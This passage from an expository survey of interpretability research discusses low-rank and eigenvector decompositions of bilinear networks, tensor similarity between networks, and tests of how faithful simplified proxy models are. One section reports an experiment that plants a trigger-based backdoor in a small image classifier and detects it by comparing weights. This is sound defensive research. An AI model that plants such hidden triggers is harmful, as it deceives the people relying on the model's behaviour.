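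All this happened in a single layer. In a deep network the error bounds would multiply from layer to layer, so low-rank descriptions that are each accurate to a fraction of a percent could give no useful guarantee about the whole network. Gross and colleagues suspect that even when the errors don't compound, there is often no short, readable reason why. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about typical cases. These would probably give much better numbers for networks of realistic size, but would no longer cover the unusual inputs on which simplified models are most likely to go wrong.

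## Networks built so that their spectral description is exact

A low-rank description of an ordinary MLP can't be carried through the nonlinearity, which acts on each neuron separately. Small errors in each matrix can also add up until the guarantee for the whole network is useless. One way to avoid both problems is to change the network itself. In a 2023 note, the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey suggested bilinear layers, which can be fully decomposed with linear algebra. Unlike concept bottleneck models, they don't require anyone to choose the concepts in advance. But the parts of an exact decomposition may still make little sense to a person.

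### From two matrices to a sum of squares

Many language models use gated MLPs, which compute two linear maps of the input, pass one through a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiply the results element by element: $g(x) = (Wx) \odot \sigma(Vx)$. A bilinear layer leaves out $\sigma$:

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx).$$

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out what follows from this change. Write $W_a$ and $V_a$ for row $a$ of each matrix, as column vectors. Neuron $a$ then computes

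$$g(x)_a = (W_a^\top x)(V_a^\top x) = x^\top (W_a V_a^\top)\, x.$$

The matrix $W_a V_a^\top$ is the neuron's interaction matrix. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the coefficient of $x_i x_j$. The layer is still nonlinear, since doubling $x$ quadruples the output, but each output is just a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs.

A further matrix $P$ maps the neurons to the layer's output. Suppose a researcher wants to explain the output along one direction $u$, such as the direction that raises a classifier's score for the digit 3. That output is a weighted sum of neurons with weights $c_a = (P^\top u)_a$, so it has an interaction matrix of its own, $Q = \sum_a c_a W_a V_a^\top$. Because $x_i x_j = x_j x_i$, only the sum $Q_{ij} + Q_{ji}$ affects the output, and one can replace $Q$ with its symmetric part $\tfrac12(Q + Q^\top)$. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$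 and perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$, which gives

$$u^\top P\, g(x) = x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i (v_i^\top x)^2.$$

Each term projects the input onto one direction, squares the result, and multiplies it by a constant, and there are no cross terms. The equation holds for every input, so it passes the strictest of the four tests of faithfulness, algebraic equality. Appending a constant 1 to the input vector extends the formula to layers with biases.

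Truncating $Q$ to its $k$ eigenvalues of largest absolute value gives the best rank-$k$ approximation, by the Eckart–Young theorem, and the error in the output is at most $|\lambda_{k+1}|\,\|x\|^2$ for every input $x$.

### Two exact readings of one product

The smallest interesting bilinear layer has a single neuron with $W = (1, 0)$ and $V = (0, 1)$, and it computes $x_1 x_2$. Its interaction matrix and the symmetric part are

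$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The symmetric part has eigenvalues $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, with eigenvectors along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Scaling these to length 1 and putting them into the formula gives

$$x_1 x_2 = \frac{(x_1 + x_2)^2 - (x_1 - x_2)^2}{4}.$$

Both sides are exact. Suppose $x_1$ measures whether a sentence contains a negation, and $x_2$ measures how negative its sentiment is. The left side can then be read naturally as the neuron responding to the two together. The right side subtracts the square of their difference from the square of their sum, which is an unnatural way to explain the neuron. Because the eigenvalues differ, the eigenvectors are unique up to sign, so the eigendecomposition gives only this unnatural description.

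Truncation makes the description less accurate. At $(1, -1)$ the product is $-1$, but the first eigenvector alone gives 0. At $(1, 1)$ the second eigenvector alone gives 0 instead of 1. Both errors are as large as the bound allows, and the two eigenvalues have the same absolute value, so their size can't determine which eigenvector to keep. The rank also depends on how one writes the layer, since the original interaction matrix has rank 1 and its symmetric part has rank 2.

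This holds beyond the example because the symmetric part of any single neuron's interaction matrix has eigenvalues $\tfrac12(W_a^\top V_a \pm \|W_a\|\|V_a\|)$, one positive and one negative unless the two rows are parallel. A layer that multiplies two different quantities should therefore have opposing pairs of eigenvectors. A single square is the natural interpretation in other cases, such as when a network must detect either a pattern or its photographic negative.

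### Eigenvectors of digit classifiers

Pearce and colleagues (ICLR 2025) began with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their network has a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear output matrix, so the decomposition covers everything up to the final scores. Each digit has its own interaction matrix with 512 eigenvalues, only a few of which are far from zero. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom segment. The negative eigenvectors mostly detect evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve where the top stroke should be.

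A few eigenvectors are enough to classify the digits. The earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), reports a loss of less than 1% accuracy when keeping ten eigenvectors per digit in a model with 300 dimensions. The later paper reports drops of about 0.01% with a handful. These tests use familiar data and compare accuracy, so they don't show whether the truncated network makes the same mistakes as the original.

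Separately trained networks also learn similar top eigenvectors. Across five training runs, the top eigenvector for a digit had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 with its counterpart in another run, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity tended to be higher for larger models. Identifiability doesn't imply this result, because it concerns a single fixed network.

Training strongly affects how readable the patterns are. Without regularisation, the top eigenvectors put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, where digits almost never reach. Adding random noise to the training images produced eigenvectors that look like strokes and digits. In the earlier paper, a model trained with noise and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) had cleaner eigenvectors than an unregularised one with the same accuracy. The messy eigenvectors are just as faithful as the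 clean ones, and arguably more useful, because they reveal overfitting that can't be seen from accuracy alone. The effect of noise on rank is less clear. According to the later paper's main text, noise lowers the rank, but in the appendix measurements, noise increases the number of important eigenvectors and weight decay reduces it.

Even a clean eigenvector can mislead when read on its own. The top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 is the leading term in an exact account of how the network recognises a 1, yet the three images that activated it most strongly were all 4s. Pearce and colleagues expect the top negative eigenvector, which responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, to cancel this effect. This is the $x_1 x_2$ problem in a trained network, because the terms make sense only together.

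In one experiment, Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on a task with a known answer. The task came from a 2023 challenge by the AI researcher Stephen Casper, in which entrants had to work out the rule behind a classifier's labels. The rule was to answer "true" if an image closely resembled one particular picture of a 1, or that picture with light and dark swapped. Other researchers had solved the challenge with a mixture of methods and some knowledge of the data. The bilinear network had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was the picture of the 1. Two weaker eigenvectors seemed to reflect overfitting and disappeared with more regularisation.

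This is good evidence that the method can recover a real mechanism from weights alone, but the task suits it unusually well. A squared dot product is large for both an image and its negative, so a single eigenvector with a threshold is almost the same as the rule. The method also doesn't work on the challenge's original network, which was not bilinear, and the bilinear version needed biases to learn a threshold that generalised.

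The last MNIST experiment used the eigenvectors to attack the network. Pearce and colleagues built masks, which are fixed patterns added to every image, for the digit 3 directly from the weights. Each mask activated one eigenvector and none of the other nine in its set. The masks don't look like a 3, but they lowered accuracy much more than the same pixels in random order, and they made the network answer 3 more often. For an unregularised network, the attack still worked when the mask was confined to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images. This result is stronger than the truncation result because it shows that the eigenvectors can predict the network's behaviour on images unlike any in the training data.

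### Eigenvectors in small language models

The task defines a classifier's ten output directions, but it doesn't define directions for the middle layers of a language model, so Pearce and colleagues took those from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters, bilinear MLPs and ordinary attention on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They then trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of the MLPs. When SAE features replace the raw inputs, the interaction matrix shows how each pair of input features contributes to one output feature.

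The main example is a feature in layer 4 that fires on words like "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. The largest entries in its table pair negation features with features that would otherwise make negative words more likely. Neither group interacts much with itself, so the output feature depends on both occurring together, as in "not bad". Two eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, stand out from the rest. A sentiment feature on its own activates both eigenvectors about equally, and their contributions cancel. Adding a negation strongly activates the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue.

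This case is nearly identical to the $x_1 x_2$ example. The readable account, a product of negation and sentiment, comes from the table of named features, and the eigenvectors are mixtures of the two. The approximation using both eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation, and 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. Squaring these gives 44% and 58% of the variance, so the two terms leave out much of what the layer computes for this feature. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked the circuit.

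They also tested many output features, adding two bilinear models with 162 million and 335 million parameters trained on web text. One eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's activation, and two gave more than 0.75 for most features. These figures cover only inputs that activate the feature. Correlations are generally lower on other inputs because small, noisy values dominate there.

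In their appendix, Pearce and colleagues report training five SAEs on the same layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before. The average two-eigenvector correlation rose from 0.17 in the shortest run to 0.59 in the longest, while reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Because the layer's weights were the same throughout, whether a feature looks low-rank depends strongly on the direction the SAE supplies, and standard measures of SAE quality barely reflect the difference. An optimistic interpretation is that longer training converges on the directions the network actually uses, but nobody has independent knowledge of those directions to check it against.

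Pearce and colleagues list the dependence on SAEs as a limitation, since SAEs bring back the reliance on data that weight-based methods were supposed to remove. They also don't guarantee that an eigenvector has a single meaning, and they expect the requirement that eigenvectors be perpendicular to cause problems when many of them matter.

### Rank across several layers

The decomposition extends to deeper networks, but the number of eigenvectors grows very quickly with depth. Each eigenvector of the top layer becomes an output direction for the layer below, and each of these directions has its own full set of eigenvectors. A two-layer model with 300 dimensions has up to 90,000 eigenvectors per digit at the lower layer. According to the earlier paper, it is doubtful that this is useful for very large models.

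Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, avoid the explosion by looking for one set of directions at each connection between layers. Their χ-net is a stack of bilinear layers with a constant 1 added to the input, so a network of $L$ layers computes a polynomial of degree up to $2^L$. The polynomial's coefficients form one enormous table, a tensor, which the layers store in factored form.

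The whole table matters because the SVD of a single layer doesn't show which of its outputs the next layer uses. If one layer copies 1,000 numbers unchanged and the next uses only the first ten, the first layer has 1,000 equal singular values, so its SVD gives no basis for discarding any of them, even though the two layers together use only ten directions.

The algorithm for finding such directions is called ODT, for orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation. Orthogonalisation works upwards from the input. It splits each layer into a part with perpendicular, unit-length components and a remainder, and multiplies the remainder into the next layer. This leaves the network's function unchanged, but a direction can no longer look important merely because one layer scales it up and the next scales it back down, a problem that affects ranking by variance. Diagonalisation then works downwards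 from the output. At each connection, it computes a matrix that records how strongly the rest of the network responds to each direction. The eigenvectors of that matrix become the new axes, in order of importance. Truncation drops the least important axes.

Dooms and colleagues ran their test on a three-layer network trained on SVHN, a harder version of MNIST made up of house numbers photographed from the street. The network had 256 dimensions and an accuracy of about 85%. They removed about 70% of the dimensions with no loss of accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. They also compared ODT with a separate SVD of each layer, using a measure of effective dimension that gives little weight to directions with small singular values.

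| Connection | Layer-by-layer SVD | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

Both columns are correct. The SVD figures count the directions each layer could use if the other layers used everything it provides, and the ODT figures count the directions the assembled network does use. Apparent rank therefore depends partly on the decomposition, and someone who ran only the SVD would conclude that this network has no compact description.

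The smallest ODT figures are so low partly because the constant input dominates. Without the constant, the effective dimension is about 14 at every layer. In the first two layers, about 90% of the weight belongs to products of some input with the constant, which are linear terms. The network is therefore close to a linear map followed by one bilinear layer. The accuracies are consistent with this, since a one-layer χ-net scored 83.8% and a three-layer one 85.4%, while a purely linear model scored 23%. It is not yet known how compact a network would be if it needed its depth.

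ODT's guarantee resembles the Eckart–Young theorem but covers the whole network at once. If the parts discarded at each connection are small enough, the truncated tensor differs from the original by at most a chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of its size. Size here means the sum of squared coefficients, which ignores the input data (images of house numbers), and a bound on the loss is left to future work. In the measurements, the loss unexpectedly dipped when about 90% of the dimensions were removed. Dooms and colleagues suggest that the network has a core that generalises and a long tail of spurious correlations. If so, the truncated network would be a better classifier but a less faithful description, because the original uses the spurious correlations.

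In the appendix, the χ-nets trail a ReLU baseline by a modest 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points in accuracy at every depth from one to four layers, although the abstract claims equal accuracy for χ-nets and conventional networks.

### Comparing networks by their coefficients

Because these networks are polynomials, one can compare two of them without running either. Two polynomials agree on every input exactly when their coefficients match, once terms such as $x_1 x_2$ and $x_2 x_1$ have been combined. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, turn this fact into a measure called tensor similarity. It applies to bilinear MLPs and also to bilinear attention, which replaces the softmax with the element-by-element product of two sets of attention scores. For networks with weight tensors $A$ and $B$,

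$$\mathrm{sim}(A, B) = \frac{\langle A, B \rangle}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}.$$

This is cosine similarity applied to whole networks. A score of 1 means one network's output is a fixed positive multiple of the other's on every input. Two classifiers with a score of 1 always rank the answers in the same order, though one may be more confident.

The simplest definition of the inner product $\langle A, B \rangle$ multiplies matching coefficients and adds the results. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prefer a version that equals the average of $A(x) \cdot B(x)$ over random inputs whose coordinates are independent and normally distributed. A formula gives this average exactly, without sampling. Both versions give a similarity of 1 only when the functions are proportional, but they can give different values below 1. For example, the similarity between $x_1 x_2$ and its one-eigenvector truncation $\tfrac14 (x_1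 + x_2)^2$ is 0.71 under the coefficient version and 0.58 under the normal-input version.

For deep networks, the full tensor is too large to write out, so the calculation goes through the layers one at a time and combines equivalent terms only within each layer. As a result, a low similarity doesn't prove that two deep networks compute different functions, although a similarity of 1 still proves that they compute proportional ones. Suppose one network forms $x_1 x_2$ and $x_3 x_4$ in its first layer and multiplies them in its second, while another forms $x_1 x_3$ and $x_2 x_4$ and multiplies those. Both compute $x_1 x_2 x_3 x_4$, but their first layers have no product in common, so the calculation gives a similarity of 0.

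In one experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues gave a network a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. They trained a one-layer network on SVHN, then continued training after stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the images and labelling those images 9. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. They then compared two groups of saved copies of the network, from before and after the backdoor was added. The table gives the average similarity within each group minus the average similarity between groups, so a higher number means a clearer separation.

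| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |

Tensor similarity detected the change without access to the trigger and identified the right digit. Comparing outputs did better only with triggered images, which a defender wouldn't have. But tensor similarity needs a copy of the network from before the attack for comparison. A change in the output for 9 could also have an innocent cause, since in a companion experiment, removing the 9s from the training data and later restoring them produced an equally clear pattern in that output. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is more thorough for detecting changes than for tracing them to the components responsible.

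They also compared 101 copies of a small language model saved during training. The model has two layers of bilinear attention, no MLPs and 2.9 million parameters, about 2.1 million of which convert tokens to vectors and back. Tensor similarity divided training into distinct stages, whereas the other measures mostly separated the earliest copies from all later ones. There is no known correct division to check these stages against, only a rough score for how well the model has learned common short phrases.

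Averaging over normally distributed inputs may also represent real data poorly. To test this, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained tiny networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, drawing the numbers from nine different distributions. For eight of them, tensor similarity had a correlation above 0.9 with the similarity of the networks' actual outputs. The correlation was only 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10, so many of the weights did not affect the answer. Photographs and text may well resemble this ninth distribution, since both occupy a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. The experiment also exposed a limit of the architecture. Without biases, a single bilinear layer gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$, and on distributions symmetric about zero the networks got no more than about half the answers right.

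### Equal functions and the meaning of their parts

The abstract of *When Are Two Networks the Same?* says that verifying faithfulness is now "a solved algebraic problem" for this class of networks. That is fair for one part of the problem. If someone proposes a small bilinear network as a description of a larger one, a score of 1 establishes that the two agree everywhere, up to scale, which testing on samples cannot do. The score would also reveal a substitute like the memorised feature in Olah's toy model, provided that both networks were polynomials.

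However, two expressions can compute the same function but describe different mechanisms. The expressions $x_1 x_2$ and $\tfrac14\left((x_1 + x_2)^2 - (x_1 - x_2)^2\right)$ have a similarity of exactly 1 because the measure is designed to ignore differences in how weights implement a function. A researcher therefore can't use it to determine whether a layer detects two things together or compares two squares. Applying the measure to one layer or one output at a time narrows down the mechanism somewhat, since a description must then match the network at intermediate points as well as at the end, but it still can't distinguish between exact descriptions of the same layer.

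The algebra also doesn't show whether a feature's label is correct. Researchers named the negation features by looking at the words that activate them most, and the interaction matrix would be just as exact if those names were wrong. A label such as "negation" is a claim about all the inputs that activate a feature, so researchers have to check it against text.

Useful descriptions are also nearly always approximate, so they score below 1, where the choice of inner product affects the score. Because the score is an average, it can hide a large disagreement on rare inputs, and nobody has established how high a score is high enough for a given purpose. For truncated eigenvectors, the bound $|\lambda_{k+1}|\,\|x\|^2$ is more informative about rare inputs because it limits the error on each input separately, though only for one layer.

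### Scale and deployed models

Bilinear layers seem to perform almost as well as standard ones. In tests on a six-layer model, Pearce and colleagues found that a version with SwiGLU, the gated layer in DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and many other deployed models, needed 6% less data than a bilinear version to reach the same loss. The difference vanished when both versions had equal training time. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained four language models of about 500 million parameters with different combinations of layers. Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear MLPs made almost no difference, and using bilinear attention as well required about 4% more data. That comparison used a single training setup, and the models with bilinear attention had 10% more parameters. Riggs estimates that the true effect of bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than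 standard attention. At a smaller size, the bilinear versions did much worse, which he attributes to training settings tuned for standard attention.

Interpretation lags far behind training. Riggs measured only the performance of such models and was still working on interpreting them. The largest bilinear model that Pearce and colleagues analysed has 335 million parameters, and they decomposed its individual MLP layers but not its softmax attention. ODT has been tried on small image classifiers. Its memory requirement grows with the cube of the network's width, reaching about 69 billion numbers per layer at a width of 4,096, which is ordinary for a deployed model. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a survey by Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), ranks interpretability as the least developed application apart from tokenisation.

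SwiGLU differs from a bilinear layer only by its gate, $\sigma(z) = z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta z)$, which becomes linear when $\beta$ is 0, so existing models might be converted instead of training new ones. Pearce and colleagues tried this on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, by lowering $\beta$ to 0 over 120 million tokens and training for another 280 million. The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that had the same extra training but kept its gates, and the gap was still shrinking. The bilinear decomposition is exact for the converted model's MLPs, but the original's gates are still nonlinear. The conversion may also have changed how the model computes its answers, so conclusions about the converted model would need testing on the original.

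## Experiments that simplify a trained network and test the result

Linear algebra can decompose a bilinear layer exactly, but most deployed networks have no bilinear layers, so researchers usually simplify these networks after training. They can then count how often the simplified model's answers differ from the original's. Friedman and colleagues did this with small transformers, on tasks where they could tell in advance which inputs resembled the training data.

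### A transformer that matches brackets

The main task was to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. After "([]", for example, only the round bracket is still open, so the next closing bracket must be round.

In 2021, Yao and colleagues wrote a transformer algorithm for this task by hand. Its first attention layer averages over all the brackets so far, counting an opening bracket as +1 and a closing bracket as −1. At position $t$, the average is the current nesting depth divided by $t$, and the MLP converts the average into a vector that points in a different direction for each depth. In the second attention layer, each position attends to the most recent opening bracket at its own depth, which is the one to close next.

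Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 such strings. Each layer had one attention head, and the vectors had 32 numbers, the smallest width that consistently gave over 99% accuracy on new strings. When they plotted the second layer's keys and queries along the leading singular vectors, the networks seemed to have learned something close to the hand-written algorithm. The direction of each vector mostly reflected depth, and its length reflected position.

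A string's structure is its pattern of opening and closing brackets regardless of type, so "([])[]" and "{()}()" have the same structure. The four test sets each contained 20,000 strings. The first combined structures from the training data with new choices of bracket type. The second and third had unseen structures, with strings of up to 32 tokens in the second and longer strings in the third. The fourth had deeper nesting than the training data. Only closing brackets at least ten positions from their partners counted towards the score. The original networks were perfect on familiar structures, nearly perfect on new ones and right about 75% of the time on the deeper strings.

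### What the simplified versions got wrong

Friedman and colleagues simplified the second attention layer in three ways. The low-rank version used the projection onto $k$ singular vectors described earlier. For the clustered version, they sorted the keys and queries from the same 1,000 training strings into groups and replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest group. The one-hot version left the keys and queries unchanged but gave all the attention to the highest-scoring token instead of spreading it over several tokens, as softmax would.

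With four of the 32 dimensions, the low-rank version made nearly the same predictions as the original network on familiar structures. On new structures it often disagreed with the original, which was almost always right. Simplifying the network by clustering produced a similar gap. Anyone who relied on these simplified versions would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

The low-rank version's errors suggest that its leading dimensions capture the difference between odd and even depths well but blur the exact depth. When it erred, it tended to attend to a bracket an even number of positions away from the correct one. One of the leading singular vectors encodes whether a depth is odd or even, which helps with matching because an even number of brackets always lies between an opening bracket and its partner.

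On the deeper strings, an eight-dimensional version made much the same mistakes as the original at shallow depths. But it did poorly at depths 11 and 12, just beyond the training range, where the original still succeeded. The simplified version could therefore explain some of the original's errors at depths seen in training, but not its behaviour at new depths.

One-hot attention failed in the opposite direction. It matched the original network closely on every test set except the deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. On those strings, the original sometimes gave the correct bracket the highest score but still put too much attention on other brackets. One-hot attention puts all of its attention on the highest-scoring bracket, which removes this weakness. A proxy can therefore be unfaithful by performing better than the original. This also matters for pretrained language models,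 since reducing the rank of a matrix sometimes improves them.

In an appendix, Friedman and colleagues also tested fresh strings drawn the same way as the training strings, and the results were nearly identical to those for long strings with unseen structures. Almost every fresh string has an unseen structure, because the number of possible structures grows so quickly with length. So the four-dimensional proxy went wrong on ordinary new samples from the training distribution, and the set of familiar structures was the unusual one. Selecting for familiar structures had left only strings of 30 tokens or fewer. Length probably does not explain the whole gap, which also appeared on unseen structures of 32 tokens or fewer. Still, a proxy can do well on familiar data partly because that data is easy.

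### Predicting computer code

Brackets follow strict rules, so Friedman and colleagues also tried a less artificial task, predicting the next character of a computer program. They trained transformers with four layers and four heads per layer on about 200,000 Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. They tested these models on new Java functions, on more deeply nested Java functions, and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one head at a time by projecting its 64-dimensional keys and queries onto the leading singular vectors. They then measured how often the simplified model agreed with the original on characters that the original predicted correctly.

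Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the unseen languages. The comparison involved only three trained models, but the difference was statistically significant at every rank tested. The gap was larger for closing brackets and for words that had already appeared in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java's reserved words, which a model can often guess from the neighbouring characters.

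One head stood out because, after it was reduced to 16 dimensions, the network agreed with the original on 75% of the characters in repeated words in Java but on as few as 61% in an unseen language. This head behaves like an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Copying works the same way in any programming language, and the original network used it in all of them. The 48 discarded dimensions apparently mattered more outside Java.

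Deeper nesting made no discernible difference to agreement over all characters. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, the context often indicates the right bracket, so the network doesn't need to track depth precisely. Their appendix gives this some support. For closing brackets alone, agreement was lower on deeper functions, and the gap grew somewhat when they randomly reassigned the bracket types and added more. A small effect on closing brackets could easily disappear in an average over all characters.

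The gap was also absent from one of two tests on SCAN, an artificial task in which a model translates instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. The simplified models performed as well on a verb that had appeared in training only in isolation as on familiar verbs. On sequences longer than those in training, there was a small but consistent gap. Low-rank proxies therefore fail on only some kinds of new input, and it is hard to predict which.

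### Why weak features get lost

One explanation Friedman and colleagues offer is that the singular vectors come from a sample of data, so they may miss directions that the network uses only on other inputs. For instance, the network may represent depths beyond ten partly along directions that hardly vary in shallower strings. Neuroscientists have had the same problem. Some cells in the retina respond only when an object moves differently from its background, and experiments with simple bars and grids could not have revealed this.

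The other explanation is that the sample contains the relevant feature, but the feature accounts for so little variance that truncation removes it. The Eckart–Young theorem doesn't rule out important features with low variance, but it doesn't show whether training produces them.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer MLP to compute two features of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned to compute both perfectly on new lists, and each had its own output, so neither was more important to the task. Yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. In a plot of the first two principal components, the activations formed two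 clusters, one for each value of the easy feature.

Lampinen and colleagues then kept only the leading components and ran the rest of the network. With two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature did not recover until they kept at least four. Removing the leading components instead reduced accuracy more on the easy feature than on the hard one. Training the network on additional easy features moved the hard one into even later components.

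The network used the weakly represented feature to produce its answers. Lampinen and colleagues computed the average difference between activations with and without each feature, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This could flip the network's answer about one feature for every input without changing its answers about the other. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change, as expected if the activations for its two values are closer together.

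Difficulty is not the only thing that affects how much variance a feature gets. Features also tend to get more if the network learns them earlier or if they occur more often in the training data. Teaching the network the hard feature first narrowed the gap between the hard and easy features but did not close it. Some image classifiers, however, represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn, and one common combination of training settings slightly favoured the hard feature. So one cannot correct for the bias by assuming that hard features are always weak.

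This experiment shows that truncation can remove a feature the network needs, but it doesn't reproduce the generalisation gap, because the hard feature disappeared on ordinary test data, where an accuracy check would have detected the loss. Explaining the bracket results also requires assuming that the network can do without the weak feature on easy inputs. Lampinen and colleagues present the connection as a possibility. Hooker and colleagues found something similar in 2019 when they removed weights from image classifiers. The damage fell mainly on a subset of images that people also find hard to classify.

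### Would broader data fix the problem?

Friedman and colleagues accept that computing the singular vectors from a wider range of inputs might narrow some of the gaps, but they did not test this. It seems likely to help with deep nesting, because none of the strings used to compute the singular vectors went beyond depth ten.

The reply is less convincing for new structures. The proxy also diverged on fresh strings from the training distribution, which supplied the 1,000 strings, and more data of the same kind would hardly change the leading singular vectors of a 32-dimensional space. The weak-feature explanation fits better here, and the remedy is to keep more dimensions or to choose them by their effect on the output, as ODT does for χ-nets. Broader data would not help with one-hot attention either, because that simplification uses no data.

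People want explanations of networks partly to predict what the networks will do in situations nobody has tried, but researchers can't include those situations in the sample without knowing what they are.

It is unclear how far these results apply to large language models. The bracket networks are tiny, and even the code models have only four layers. A large model may have more redundant paths for the same information, so losing a few dimensions would do less harm. But Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time, and explaining a whole behaviour usually involves many components. They expect that simplifying these together could produce larger gaps.

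### Truncating the weights of networks that learned arithmetic

Unlike those experiments, which compressed activations, *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Xu, a preprint dated 2025 but released in February 2026) compresses weights. The networks are small transformers that learned three operations modulo 97 (keeping only the remainder after division by 97): $x + y$, $xy$ and $x^2 + y^2$. The operations share the same transformer layers, but each has its own output matrix. The networks first memorised the training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly, which researchers call grokking. Half of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers were used for training and half for testing.

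There were 15 runs, covering three sizes of network, from 315,000 to 2.2 million parameters, and five strengths of weight decay. Every run ended with an average accuracy above 97%. Xu then tried to rebuild each final network from a compressed record of how its weights had changed since the start of training, using three methods:

| Method of compressing the shared layers | Accuracy across the 15 runs |
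|---|---|
| Cut the change in each matrix to rank 64 | 3–87% |
| Flatten and stack the changes in all matrices, then keep half of the SVD components | 1–11% |
| Keep five principal components of the path the weights took during training | 93–99% |

For the last method, Xu treated all the weights at one moment as a single long vector and collected these vectors throughout training. Their principal components are the main directions in which the whole network moved. A few of these components suffice, but truncating the changes to the individual matrices fails. At rank 50, the truncated changes kept about 88% of the total squared size, yet the networks still performed at chance. Xu concludes from this contrast that the learned solution is low-rank "globally" but full-rank "locally".

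The contrast is real, but the global result is less impressive than it sounds. Each of the five directions contains a number for every weight in the network, so together they are not a short description. The final change in the weights is a single direction that would rebuild the network perfectly on its own. The principal components also come from copies of the network saved during the same training run, which are rarely available for a pretrained model.

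The local half has a more serious problem. Xu truncated the change $W_{\text{final}} - W_{\text{init}}$ and added the result back to $W_{\text{init}}$, the random starting weights. Weight decay shrinks those starting weights at every step. In the smallest network with the weakest decay, which needed about 157,000 steps, the reported settings would shrink them to less than a millionth of their original size. The change is then roughly the learned weights minus a full-rank random matrix, so truncating it would leave much of the starting noise in the rebuilt network even if the learned weights were low-rank.

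This could account for much of the pattern. Subtracting a fixed random matrix moves the network in one direction through weight space, but the matrix has full rank. This could also explain why accuracy at rank 64 fell from 67% to 3.5% in the smallest network as weight decay increased, although the spread of singular values hardly changed. Stronger decay tends to make the learned weights smaller, so the same leftover noise would reduce accuracy more. Truncating $W_{\text{final}}$ directly would test this explanation, but Xu reports no such experiment.

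The study also does not isolate the effect of truncating a single matrix, because every experiment truncates all the shared matrices at once and errors from 12 or 24 matrices accumulate. Xu's claim in the introduction that truncating a single matrix destroys performance is therefore not tested directly. Accuracy stayed above 99% when the output matrices were truncated to rank 64, but their rank cannot exceed 97 anyway. Xu apparently ran each combination of size and weight decay only once.

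Another of Xu's results suggests that the three operations are partly separable in the weights. For each operation, Xu found ten directions in weight space to which the error on that operation was most sensitive, and removed them from the final weights. Removing the directions for addition lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other operations by less than one point. An SVD of the weight changes does not find these directions, because it does not depend on what the network is supposed to compute.

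### Directions that work only when someone intervenes

If variance and matrix size are poor guides, one could search directly for directions that control the output. The usual tool is activation patching. A researcher runs the network on one input, saves some activations, and inserts them while the network processes another input. Patching along a unit vector $v$ changes only one direction:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \left(v^\top h' - v^\top h\right) v,$$

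where $h$ is the activation on the current input and $h'$ is the saved one. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find a $v$ for which the patch has the desired effect. The result is as compact as possible, a single direction, and it comes with causal evidence.

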